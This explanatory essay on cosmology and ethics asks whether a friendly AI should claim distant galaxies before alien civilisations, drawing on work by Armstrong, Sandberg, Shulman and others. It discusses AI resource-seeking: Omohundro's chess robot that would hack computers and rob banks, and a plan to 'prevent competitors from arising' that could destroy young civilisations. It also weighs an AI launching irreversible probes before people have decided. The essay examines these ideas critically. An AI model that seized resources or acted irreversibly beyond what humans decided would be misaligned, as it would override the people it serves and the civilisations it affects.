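# Should a Friendly AI Claim the Reachable Universe Before Alien Civilisations Do?

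## The reachable universe and how an AI could settle it

A friendly AI is an artificial intelligence far more capable than people that reliably pursues what humans want, or would want on reflection. Many researchers now call this "aligned AI". Nobody has built one, but there is a good deal of writing on what one could do over very long timescales, much of it about space. Almost all the matter and energy that people or their descendants could ever use lies in other galaxies. A capable enough AI could start sending machines to those galaxies well before people had decided what to do with them.

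Suppose an AI that serves humanity could launch its first intergalactic probes tomorrow. It asks people what to do with the galaxies and gets no usable answer. Some want to fill them with human descendants, some want to leave them as they are, and most have never considered the matter. The AI could launch the probes anyway, with instructions to take control of what they find and hold it until people decide, or it could keep them at home until then. Supporters of an immediate launch worry that an alien civilisation might take the galaxies in the meantime. Critics answer that holding matter unused wastes it, that the expansion should wait, or that it shouldn't happen at all. The dispute is partly about values, but it also depends on the physics of how much of the universe anyone can reach and what it would take to get there.

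### Why the reachable region is finite

The space between galaxies is expanding, and the expansion has been speeding up for the past six billion years or so. Cosmologists attribute this acceleration to dark energy, a form of energy that fills space and does not thin out as space grows. In the standard model, large cosmic distances will eventually double about every 12 billion years. The distance to a faraway galaxy grows while a craft is travelling towards it, and if the galaxy starts far enough away, the craft never arrives.

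The limit comes from a short calculation. Let a(t) be the scale factor, the size of space at time t relative to its size today. Cosmologists usually divide the expansion out of their distances, so that a galaxy now 10 billion light years away keeps that figure for ever, and they call the result comoving distance. Light covers one light year of comoving distance this year and 1/a(t) light years in a year at time t, which is less and less as space grows. The total for all future time is

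r = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to infinity.

Because the scale factor of the universe, a(t), ends up growing exponentially, something leaving Earth now at nearly the speed of light can reach only those galaxies that are currently within a finite distance. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). The sphere within it is called the reachable universe. It is much smaller than the observable universe, which has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, and it contains less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can in principle see today. It includes some galaxies that are receding from Earth faster than light, as galaxies do beyond about 14.4 billion light years. A signal can still reach galaxies somewhat beyond that distance because the expansion of space carries the signal along too.

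Each year of delay shrinks the radius of the reachable universe by about one light year. Ord calculates that this removes roughly one part in 5 billion of the volume, or about three galaxies a year, which is thousands of stars every second. At that rate, it would take 50 million years to lose 1%. After some 150 billion years, the only galaxies still in reach would be the 55 in the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way and is held together by gravity.

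Other estimates put the loss at about one galaxy a year, and the difference comes mostly from what counts as a galaxy. Ord uses a density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years, which gives about 17.5 billion in the reachable universe. He rounds this up to 20 billion because nobody knows how many small, faint galaxies there are. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, count only "bright" galaxies and estimate that the observable universe has 170 billion of them, compared with Ord's 400 billion galaxies. At their density, the shell of space lost each year holds a little over one galaxy. The fraction lost is the same under either count, so it is the better number to argue from.

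All of this assumes that dark energy is constant, as in the standard model, so that w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, equals −1. When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10% of −1. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and the reachable region stays finite. If w were above −1/3, there would be no limit to how many galaxies a craft could eventually reach, and no need to worry about galaxies slipping out of reach. Ord notes that a civilisation would still eventually meet others on every side, so its share would remain limited. If w were below −1, the expansion would eventually pull apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, leaving much less time to do anything.

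### From one planet to every galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how to settle the reachable universe because they wanted to know whether travel between galaxies is so hard that it explains why no aliens have turned up here. They designed a plausible project from known physics and estimated the resources it would need. Their two broad assumptions were that engineers will eventually manage whatever nature already does, including self-replication and intelligence, and that people can automate any task they can perform. A friendly AI would supply much of what those assumptions require. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked Sandberg how hard settling the stars would be for a civilisation with human-level or better AI.

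To power the project, Armstrong and Sandberg propose capturing a large part of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate mirrors and collectors in orbit. The material would come from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, would come to about 3.9 kilograms per square metre. That equals a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, which is more than enough for a mirror.

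Taking a planet apart requires far more energy than any initial power station could deliver, so the scheme uses its power to build more power stations. It begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Machines use the power to mine rock and throw it into space, factories turn the rock into solar collectors, and the collectors beam power back to the mines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that collectors deliver a third of the energy that falls on them, that a tenth of the delivered energy goes into lifting material, and that five years pass between mining rock and getting power from the collectors made from it. Power then rises in five-year jumps, in a pattern that approximates exponential growth. Under these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

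The precise figures matter less than whether the loop closes. Armstrong (2018), in *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, called this the main assumption: an inefficient loop would still finish the job in a reasonable time, but without a loop the planet would not be taken apart. In the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, its author describes rebuilding the model and objects that the original leaves out refining materials and building infrastructure. The objection is only partly fair, since the original budget sets aside nine tenths of the energy for reprocessing and losses, though it does not include the factories. The same author thinks five years per cycle is too slow for advanced AI, which would shorten the estimate.

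A probe here is a small self-replicating craft that can build an industry, including more probes, from whatever matter it finds on arrival. Sending something that can multiply takes far fewer resources than sending a fleet. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a 30-gram replicator. They compare it to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak, in effect a large solar-powered factory for more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a detailed design that Robert Freitas published in 1980. Magnetic guns or lasers near the Sun would accelerate the probe, so it wouldn't need to carry fuel for its departure.

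Armstrong and Sandberg would launch probes towards every reachable galaxy at roughly the same time, rather than have settlers hop from star to star as science fiction usually does. Once a probe is coasting, reaching a far galaxy takes longer than reaching a near one but needs scarcely more energy.

Stopping is the hard part, since the probe has to bring its brakes along. A rocket must slow down its own unused fuel as well as its payload, and the relativistic rocket equation expresses the consequence:

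Δv = c · tanh( (I/c) · ln(m₀/m₁) ),

where Δv is the speed to shed, m₀ the mass before braking, m₁ the mass after it, and I the effective exhaust speed. The required mass grows exponentially with the speed. To stop 30 grams from half the speed of light, a fission rocket needs a starting mass of about 31 tonnes. To stop the same 30 grams from 99% of light speed, it would need more mass than Jupiter has. Each type of engine therefore has a sensible top speed. Armstrong and Sandberg choose 50% of light speed for fission, with a 35-tonne probe; 80% for fusion, with a 15-tonne probe; and 99% for rockets that burn matter with antimatter, with a probe of only 5 kilograms.

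The "six hours" in the paper's title is the time the swarm would need to collect the launch energy for the fusion version. That is enough for about 1.5 billion probes, two for each target galaxy, assuming that the swarm captures a third of the Sun's output and the launchers waste half of that. The energy the probes carry away equals about one hour of the Sun's full output. The fission version takes half an hour of the swarm's time and the antimatter version a bit over two hours. With 500-tonne replicators, the fusion launch would need 11,400 years of sunlight, which is long for any society we know of but negligible compared with the travel times.

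On arrival, a probe would land on an asteroid or planet, build another solar swarm and send a second generation of probes to the other stars in that galaxy. Two or three generations would reach every star. Ord calculates that craft travelling at a constant speed would reach half of the galaxies within their range in 30 billion years and 90% in 60 billion. Stars will still be shining in nearly all of these galaxies then.

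### How reach depends on speed

A coasting probe loses speed along the way, so the often-quoted cube rule overestimates how much of the reachable universe slow probes could reach. The rule assumes that a craft holds a steady fraction of light speed, which would give it the same fraction of light's range. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a craft at half light speed would reach an eighth of the reachable universe, and one at a tenth would reach a thousandth.

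As space expands, the momentum of anything moving freely through it falls in proportion to 1/a(t). Light can't slow down, so its wavelength stretches, while a slow craft loses speed. In the simplest case, space grows exponentially at a rate H and a craft sets off at a speed v₀ well below that of light. If its engines held it at v₀, it would eventually cover a comoving distance of v₀/H. If it coasted, it would cover half that distance, v₀/2H. Very fast craft slow down less because, near light speed, a large loss of momentum causes only a small loss of speed. A probe launched at 99% of light speed would still be moving at 96% after losing half its momentum, while one launched at 50% would be down to 28%. Heyl's *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* makes the same point about human travellers, who would have to keep working to maintain their speed.

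Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives the numbers for a realistic expansion history. A probe launched at half light speed coasts to 1.24 billion parsecs (a parsec is about 3.26 light years), against a limit of about 4.7 billion for light. The limit is a little lower than Ord's 16.5 billion light years because the calculation uses slightly older measurements of the expansion. Set beside Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for faster probes, the penalty for coasting looks like this:

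| Launch speed | Coasting reach (billion light years) | Bright galaxies reached | Share of light's volume, coasting | Share if speed held steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 116 million | 2% | 13% |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 12% | 51% |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 65% | 97% |

Switching from fission to antimatter brakes multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by about 35, whereas the cube rule would give a factor of eight. Probes can recover some of the lost range by stopping on the way and setting off again at full speed. Sandberg finds that one stop every billion years nearly doubles the range of a half-light-speed probe, to 2.31 billion parsecs, which is almost as far as a craft that never slows would get. At 80% of light speed, the gain is about 60%. Each stop needs a suitable source of matter and a working industry to relaunch from, though only one probe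 has to make the next leg.

Distance also limits what the senders could learn. Past about 8.2 billion light years, half the radius of the reachable universe, a probe could arrive but its reports would never get back to Earth. Ord estimates that around 2 billion galaxies lie within that distance, which leaves out the great majority of the galaxies a probe could reach.

### What nobody has demonstrated

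No one has built a machine that copies itself from raw rock, let alone one that weighs 30 grams, and no one has automated an industry from mine to finished product without people. These seem the most likely requirements to be met if a friendly AI exists, since it would do the engineering, but it could not change the conditions between galaxies.

Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. They assume that a probe can survive anything smaller and repair itself, and that it folds down to a frontal area of one square centimetre. The number of probes needed to get one through is then exp(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the frontal area and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies this comes to 31, and they allow 40. But because the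 density is in the exponent, ten times as many large grains would raise the number to some 700 trillion probes for each of those galaxies. They say that such a density would make it problematic to leave the Local Group at all. That seems too pessimistic, since by their own formula clusters a few tens of millions of light years away would still be easy to reach. Sandberg later noted evidence that interstellar dust may include more heavy grains than expected. This would mainly affect the journey out of the Milky Way, and he and Armstrong had already suggested staging points outside the densest regions.

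The rocket figures are also sensitive to their assumptions. The fission design assumes that the engine extracts 90% of the theoretical energy of its fuel. At 50%, which Armstrong and Sandberg think current reactor designs could exceed, their equation gives a mass of roughly 3,400 tonnes to stop the same 30 grams, about a hundred times the mass needed at 90%. The launch would then use a couple of days of sunlight instead of half an hour. That is still a small amount of energy, and the paper's broad conclusion holds despite errors of this size. A probe could also slow down without a rocket, by using a magnetic sail to brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field, and the most distant probes would arrive with little speed left to lose. Armstrong credits the engineer Eric Drexler with the idea of carrying a gun and firing the payload backwards out of it.

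Endurance is harder to assess. A fusion-braked probe on a long route would have to keep working for billions of years, then navigate, brake, land and start an industry. Time dilation helps very little at 80% of light speed, because clocks on board still run at three fifths of the normal rate. Ord lists resistance to damage, self-repair and redundancy as possible strategies, and nothing in known physics rules them out. But engineers have no experience with anything close to this timescale, and redundancy would not protect against a flaw shared by every probe.

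### Other civilisations

If an AI from Earth could settle the reachable universe, an alien civilisation's AI could too. An expanding civilisation spreads outward and takes control of the resources it reaches, and two that start far apart will eventually meet at a frontier. Armstrong and Sandberg reversed their calculation to count the galaxies from which a civilisation could already have reached Earth. A civilisation that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. If it left five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number rises to 388 million. None appears to have arrived, which suggests that such civilisations are rare, though estimates of how rare differ widely. A civilisation starting today could also compete with ours for galaxies even if it could never reach Earth. Ord calculates that any civilisation now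 within 33 billion light years could in principle reach some of the same galaxies as our probes. We would have little warning of an alien frontier's approach. One advancing at half the speed of light would become visible from Earth only after covering half the distance here, and a faster one would leave less time between first sight and arrival.

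## The case for claiming space first and deciding its use later

If an alien frontier could arrive with little warning, a friendly AI could not safely wait to see one before acting. The claim-first strategy is to settle space and secure its resources as fast as possible, then decide what to use them for. The case for it is scattered over essays and forum posts and rests on five premises, each of which has its own critics.

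1. Resources help with almost any goal that people might eventually settle on. People who want space left untouched reject this.
2. Rivals may take whatever we leave, and that would be a loss. The size of the danger depends on how common expanding civilisations are and when they set out. It stops mattering if aliens would use the galaxies as well as we would.
3. Whoever takes a galaxy first can keep it. Critics doubt that a claim would survive an attack, or that the machines holding it would stay loyal to human purposes for billions of years.
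4. Claiming is cheap. A race against rivals could make it expensive, by using up much of what the racers hoped to win.
5. People can put off using what the AI claims without losing much. Some critics see idle resources (matter and energy under control but not yet put to any final use) as waste from the first day. Others point to what decays in storage, or argue that the launch itself settles things people should have decided first.

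If all five premises hold, a friendly AI should claim space early and hold it until people decide how to use it. The second premise makes this urgent, because without rivals people could argue for a million years and lose only 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies to cosmic expansion.

### What more resources are good for

AI theorists describe gathering resources as a convergent instrumental goal, meaning that agents with very different ends would all want resources as a means to those ends. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot that cares only about winning chess games. It would still want more computing power, and money for chess books. It would want them soon, because it could then use them for longer and stop others from using them. Most resources are in space, so Omohundro expects such systems to try to be first in every region they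 explore. Most of the claim-first strategy therefore follows without any assumption about what humans want.

Omohundro meant this as a warning. The same robot would have reason to break into computers and rob banks, and he describes these drives as tendencies that a system acts on unless its goals contradict them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power is useful for many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Most people pursue money at times, but very few rob a bank. So the usefulness of resources doesn't by itself show that a friendly AI should take every galaxy within range.

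The case for claiming first depends on claims using few resources. If taking one more galaxy uses almost none, a small chance that it will be useful is enough to justify taking it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the convergence thesis its best-known form, argued that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to defend the planet and to work out how best to run it. But he was describing an agent with no serious rivals, while the claim-first case is about an agent that may have them. He conceded that the possible existence of other superintelligences complicates the reasoning in ways that nobody fully understands.

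Gallow disputes the premise in *Instrumental Divergence*. He used decision theory to study how an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose, and found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its existing desires. But he did not think such an agent was more likely than not to choose what brings it more resources. One reader objected that his models contain no action resembling gathering resources, which would make this last result less surprising.

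The dispute matters less for a friendly AI, because its goals are not drawn at random. It serves people who haven't decided what they want, and most of what they might choose (more people, longer lives, knowledge, safety) takes matter and energy. There are at least two exceptions. People who care only about the next few centuries have no use for galaxies that a probe needs millions of years to reach, though they would object only to the resources used. People who want the galaxies left as they are would object to launching the probes at all.

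### Rivals and the advantage of being first

Even people with no ambitions in space might want to hold some of it for protection. Miller and Felton argued in 2017 that a civilisation which does not settle its neighbourhood risks losing resources to others and eventually being overcome by them. A peaceful civilisation could still face an aggressive species that evolved elsewhere. This is a good reason to hold the nearer galaxies as a buffer, but a much weaker reason to hold the far ones. Beyond about 8.2 billion light years, neither our probes' reports nor anything the probes met could reach Earth, so whoever held those galaxies from then on would not threaten people here.

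The third premise rests on the idea that a latecomer arrives with a payload of grams or tonnes, while the holder has had time to build an industry on the scale of a galaxy. But nobody has any experience of war at such distances. In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Carlsmith said people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favours the defender, a confidence he did not share. A commenter on the talk put the chance that it does at perhaps 80%. If that is right, there is about a one in five chance that being first secures much less than the strategy assumes.

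### Eudaimonians and Locusts

The claim that people can put off using resources comes mostly from the researcher Carl Shulman. In 2012 he imagined two civilisations that start expanding near each other at about the same time, in a reachable universe that is otherwise empty. The Eudaimonians like to use star systems to create large numbers of people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about spreading as fast as they can, and they produce either much less welfare or more misery than happiness. The Locusts seem bound to win, since the Eudaimonians use resources for good lives that they could have used for probes.

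Shulman answered that the Eudaimonians can expand at close to the maximum speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then divert resources to welfare. Until then, they behave almost exactly like the Locusts.

The probes have to carry the plan with them, so the remaining handicap is the weight of the instructions. A probe that can cross between galaxies and build an industry already needs an AI, a large stock of astronomical observations and a technical library. Shulman guessed that these might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Directives about what to do in the end might add one part in a billion to that. The data store is also only a small part of the probe, which carries engines, fuel and construction machinery. If the store makes up a thousandth of the probe's total mass, the directives add one part in a trillion to that mass.

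Shulman supposed that they would slow the probe in the same proportion. This assumption favours the Locusts, because with a given launch energy a probe's speed falls by a smaller fraction than its mass rises. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would have travelled 9,999,999,999.99 light years, a gap that light crosses in under four days. Chance differences in the spacing of stars or in collisions along the way would matter far more.

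The accelerating expansion of space would stop both civilisations from spreading long before this lag let the Locusts overtake the Eudaimonians. Suppose the two start 10 light years apart. A lag of one part in a trillion cancels a head start of that size only after 10 trillion light years, which is about 600 times the radius of the reachable universe. Without that limit, in an infinite space full of unclaimed matter, the Locusts would pull steadily ahead from that point. Their probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything, leaving the Eudaimonians a sphere perhaps billions of light years across.

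None of this makes the Eudaimonians win, because two equally fast civilisations divide the galaxies between them. Shulman estimated that an even split without waste could be half as good as having everything. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the plan works only for a civilisation patient enough to compete as aggressively as the rest and then stop, which takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Another comment answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. That is true as long as copying errors don't alter the program along the way.

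### How far the argument extends

Shulman's reasoning also works for values other than happiness. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Buhler calls the general point the "convergent preemptive colonization argument". Agents whose values seem ill suited to expansion could still settle space first, so as not to fall behind, and pursue what they value later. He raises this as a difficulty for his own thesis that competition for space favours the values most conducive to grabbing it. If nearly all agents expand first, competition does little to eliminate values that seem less suited to expansion.

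Buhler thinks Shulman's argument is "far from unassailable", and that a lot depends on which values one has in mind. Postponement protects a value only if claiming space doesn't already violate it. A civilisation that regards its own spread as a kind of pollution cannot spread first and honour that value later. A comment on the essay describes a worse case, in which the only route to the most advanced technology involves creating software that suffers. Civilisations that refused to create it would lose to those that tolerated the suffering and those that never cared about it.

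In AI safety, Paul Christiano considered a similar idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The idea is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". A galaxy held in reserve is a highly flexible form of influence because its use can be decided later. But the claim applies to groups of similar size, and copying a rival's strategy would not overcome its advantage if it set out a billion years ago.

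Wei Dai, replying to the post, pointed out that capturing flexible influence doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Christiano agreed that he worried about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to spoil it. An AI could carry out the claim-first strategy perfectly and then hand the galaxies to people who make a terrible decision about how to use them.

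Carlsmith doubts that the two sides are equal in the race. His Locusts might burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% faster. Eudaimonians who matched them would have nothing left, and the two sides could not bargain, because burning resources is what the Locusts want. Shulman had expected the temptation to burn resources for speed to fade as the reachable universe filled up and extra speed gained fewer new galaxies. The disagreement depends on how much speed a civilisation can gain by burning more, an engineering question that neither of them settles.

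### Capture, store and wait

In 2019 a writer on the forum LessWrong, under the name Diffractor, described the whole plan, which is to go as fast as possible, capture as many galaxies as possible, store their mass and energy in a stable form, prevent competitors from arising, and wait until the universe is cold before starting to compute. The reason for waiting is that erasing information takes less energy at lower temperatures, so the same store of energy may allow more computation later.

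Diffractor argues for speed on the grounds that reaching a galaxy like the Milky Way one year earlier secures one more year of its starlight, about 1.6 × 10⁴⁴ joules. The Sun would take about 13 billion years to emit that much at its present brightness. Diffractor adds that the gain is smaller for very distant galaxies, where only dim red stars will be left by the time a probe arrives. Rival civilisations would reduce the total that any one civilisation could capture, but they would strengthen the reason to hurry.

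On this plan, people lose nothing by taking time to deliberate if the most productive use of the energy comes at the end, because the AI would have left it unused for an immense time even with full instructions. This strengthens the case, but only for some goals. Diffractor was writing about agents who value outcomes in proportion to the computation they can run. People who wanted biological descendants living under real suns would have to begin while the suns were still shining.

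The clause about competitors also goes beyond claiming space. Taken literally, it would require the AI to prevent new civilisations from developing anywhere in its territory. One reader objected that the probes might destroy young alien civilisations or stop later ones from appearing. A friendly AI could leave the clause out and still hold the lifeless matter around other stars, but it would then have to share its territory with any civilisation that evolved there.

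### Orders that follow the probes

Unlike the Eudaimonians, the people in the claim-first case launch before they know what they want. Shulman had allowed for this too, since a probe could be programmed to comply with orders sent after it, which can travel at the speed of light and so move faster than the probe.

Suppose that a probe leaves at a speed v, written as a fraction of light speed, and that people send their decision T years later. After t years the probe has covered vt light years and the message has covered t − T. The two are equal when t = T/(1 − v), so the message overtakes the probe at a distance of

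d = vT / (1 − v) light years,

ignoring the expansion of space. For any galaxy beyond that distance, the orders arrive before the probe does. For a nearer one, the probe waits T − d(1/v − 1) years after landing, where d is now the distance to the galaxy. After a million years of deliberation, the figures are these:

| Probe speed | Distance at which the orders overtake it (light years) | Wait in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away | Wait in a galaxy 50 million light years away |
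|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1 million | none | none |
| 80% | 4 million | 375,000 years | none |
| 90% | 9 million | 722,000 years | none |
| 99% | 99 million | 975,000 years | 495,000 years |

Even if the probe travels at 99% of light speed, a million years of argument on Earth would delay the use of only those galaxies within 99 million light years. At Ord's average density, there are about 3,700 of these, fewer than one in two million of the galaxies the probe could reach.

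Cosmic expansion makes it easier for a message to catch up with a probe, because a coasting probe slows down while light does not. It also sets a deadline, because light sent too late will never reach the most distant probes. A probe launched at 99% of light speed coasts to about 13.3 billion light years, roughly two billion short of the limit for light in the same calculation. That limit shrinks by at most one light year a year, so people would have about two billion years to send the message.

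Readers of Diffractor's post had argued over this. One considered the launch irreversible and would rather spend a million years thinking first, even if that meant losing galaxies. Another proposed launching probes slow enough for a later, faster probe to catch if people changed their minds. The reply was that anyone able to build a faster probe should send it anyway, since arriving earlier is worth so much. Messages avoid the problem because they overtake even the fastest probes. People could even order a probe still in flight not to land. If they concluded after a million years that distant galaxies should stay wild, they could keep nearly all of them that way, except the few thousand nearest, where fast probes would already have started work.

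Even so, people would send orders to most of the reachable galaxies without ever hearing what the probes had found there. The probes would also have to recognise a genuine order and obey it after a very long silence. Whether they would is part of the larger problem of keeping claimed space for human use.

### Expanding promptly and hurrying AI

These arguments assume that a friendly AI already exists. They support the modest claim that such an AI should begin expanding promptly, though not necessarily at once. In the same discussion, a reader noted that a civilisation should keep improving its probes as long as another day of design work saves more than a day of travel. Over 10 billion light years, raising the speed from 99% to 99.1% of light speed saves about 10 million years, again ignoring the expansion of space.

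Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, goes much further and concludes from the threat of aliens that humanity should speed up AI development. In this thought experiment, Naudé, an economist, argues that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an AI, and gives two reasons to fear one. The first is the "dark forest" idea from Cixin Liu's science fiction. No civilisation can be sure that another is friendly or won't overtake it technologically, so each does best to hide, and to strike first if it finds another. The second is competition for resources. Naudé cites Hanson's estimate that we should meet an expanding civilisation in around 500 million years, and reasons that we may need advanced AI to detect such rivals and defend ourselves. In a footnote, he says that an alien AI may eventually wipe out humanity if we don't have artificial general intelligence,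 and that with it we have at least a small chance of survival.

That footnote compares building advanced AI with never building it. At most, it shows that people should build it sometime in the next few hundred million years. Naudé also supposes that some aliens may have a head start of hundreds of millions of years, which getting AI a few decades sooner would hardly reduce.

Hurrying would also gain very little. Counting only the galaxies lost to cosmic expansion, getting a friendly AI a century earlier saves about one part in 50 million of the reachable universe. If hurrying lowered the chance that the AI would be friendly by more than that proportion, people would lose more than they gained, assuming that an unfriendly AI would leave them nothing. Even if rivals made the loss from delay a thousand times larger, the break-even point would be one part in 50,000, and it is hard to believe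 that anyone could rush the development of such a machine and add so little risk. Naudé himself writes that nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI with human values. He quotes Bostrom's estimate that each century of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives, but Bostrom used the scale of that loss to argue for reducing the risk of catastrophe.

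An unfriendly AI, such as Omohundro's chess robot, would also have every reason to claim each region of the universe first, and it would start from Earth, where we live. A civilisation that rushed to build its AI because it feared distant rivals could end up building an unfriendly one, which would be a much closer rival than those it feared.

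## The objection that resources held unused are wasted

After a friendly AI claims a large part of the reachable universe, people may still be debating what to do with it. The fifth premise of the claim-first case was that little is lost by waiting for them to decide. Many people find that hard to accept, because billions of galaxies that could support good lives would support none, perhaps for a million years, on the orders of a machine built to serve humanity.

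### What Bostrom counted

The best-known numbers behind this objection come from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. The title is his name for the value lost for as long as cosmic resources support no worthwhile lives. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, and that machinery around a single star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. He put the processing power of a human brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second or less. Together, the stars could then run this many simulated people at once:

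10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer every second. Bostrom also gave an estimate for readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person. It assumes 10 billion biological humans around an average star, and the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković had reached a much higher figure by another method. He supposed that a civilisation could use a tenth of the supercluster's starlight for computing at the temperature of empty space. He divided the resulting number of bits by 10²³, the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate of the complexity of a human being, and got 5 × 10⁴⁶ lifetimes lost per century. Bostrom thought this relied too heavily on technology that nobody has outlined. The divisor also looks too small. Dyson derived it from the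 energy a person gives off in about one second, so the total seems to be in seconds of experience rather than lifetimes. Dividing by the 2.5 billion seconds in an 80-year life gives about 2 × 10³⁷ lives, a little below Bostrom's figure.

Bostrom was writing about delay in settling space, so his argument supports claiming it early, though he put safety well ahead of speed. Critics of the claim-first strategy can apply his count of lost lives to the period after the claim, since a galaxy that is guarded but unused supports no more lives than one that nobody has reached.

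The word "waste" covers several different complaints, however. One is that worthwhile lives are not being lived in the meantime. Another is that people alive now may die before they benefit. A third is that nobody may ever use the resources, because of an accident, a war or a change in the holder's aims. The term "astronomical waste" originally meant the loss from a late start, but the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* points out that writers often use it for the far bigger loss if humanity dies out and never expands.

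### Lives that come later

Bostrom assumed that lives count equally whenever they occur, and that one person's welfare counts just as much when many others are also happy. On that view, postponing lives doesn't reduce total welfare if the same matter supports the same lives a million years later.

Whether a delay really leaves the total unchanged depends on what brings the future to an end. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the value of humanity's existence as a curve over time, with the total as the area beneath it. Let v₀ be the value per year now, v_τ the value per year at the end, and δt a short delay. If the end comes on a fixed date, the delay costs about

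(v_τ − v₀) δt,

because people spend extra time at today's level and lose the same amount of time at the final level. If the end moves back along with everything else, the delay adds v₀ δt, since the later future happens in full and the years of waiting come on top of it. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, gives the Sun burning out as an example of a fixed end, and using up resources too early as an example of one that moves.

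A claimed galaxy contains some resources that are lost if unused and others that can be stored. Its stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, and nobody can recover the light that escapes, but stored matter can be used later. Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives a century is therefore a fair estimate of what people forgo by letting starlight escape, given his assumptions about computing, but it greatly overstates the loss from keeping a store that someone will use later. For anyone who cares only about the total, what matters is how much fuel disappears during the wait and how likely it is that the rest never gets used.

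Some people deny that value adds up across lives. They may care about average welfare, for instance, so that doubling the number of happy people does not double the value. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that arguments from astronomical numbers can still work on such views if the population unaffected by the choice is also astronomically large. When that population is so large, each extra life of above-average welfare raises the average by nearly the same small amount, so the benefits almost add up. But an average over everyone who ever lives doesn't depend on when they live either, so it gives no reason to object to postponement as such.

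### Counting the present for more

The complaint that lives go unlived in the meantime holds only if there is some reason to prefer good things sooner. Economists routinely discount future benefits, but not all of their reasons apply here. As Ord explains, they discount money partly because people can invest it and partly because later recipients are likely to be richer, and neither reason makes a later life worth less. They also discount for the risk that nobody will be around to benefit, which should be counted as part of the chance that the resources are never used. The remaining reason is pure time preference, or caring less about something simply because it happens later. Ord rejects it, as most moral philosophers do, and cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when benefits reached others.

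A positive rate does have defenders. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta* (delta is the economists' symbol for the rate), Mogensen argues that people may favour their own generation over later ones, and that philosophers who want a rate of zero have tended to neglect such reasons.

Suppose that value shrinks at a constant rate ρ per year. A resource left idle for T years then loses a share 1 − exp(−ρT) of its value. At 1% a year, it loses 63% in a century. In *The Further Future* (1983), Derek Parfit applied this kind of discounting to deaths. At 5% a year, he wrote, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. With exact compounding, reaching that ratio takes about 425 years. Parfit distinguished this discounting from doubt about whether the later deaths will happen.

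But the same discount applies to the journey. Light takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and a discount rate of 1% a year over that time multiplies the value of anything done there by exp(−25,000), which has more than 10,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. No number of lives that anyone has proposed for a galaxy could make up for that. For a galaxy 10 billion years away to keep even a third of its value, the rate would have to be around one part in 10 billion a year, and at that rate leaving resources idle for a million years reduces their value by only 0.01%. So people whose constant discount rate is high enough to make idle galaxies a serious loss have almost no reason to race for the distant ones.

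Tarsney's *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models a civilisation whose resources grow with the cube of time as it spreads. Any constant discount rate, however small, eventually outweighs that growth. If stars are evenly spread, the discounted value at time t after departure is proportional to t³ exp(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate, and it peaks at t = 3/ρ. At 1% a year, the peak comes 300 years after departure, when even the fastest probes are still deep inside the Milky Way.

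Both concerns apply in a middle range of rates. At one part in a million a year, Andromeda keeps about 8% of its value, and leaving it idle for a million years would lose 63% of that. But this affects only the nearest galaxies, because orders sent after a million years of debate would still reach nearly all the others before the probes did.

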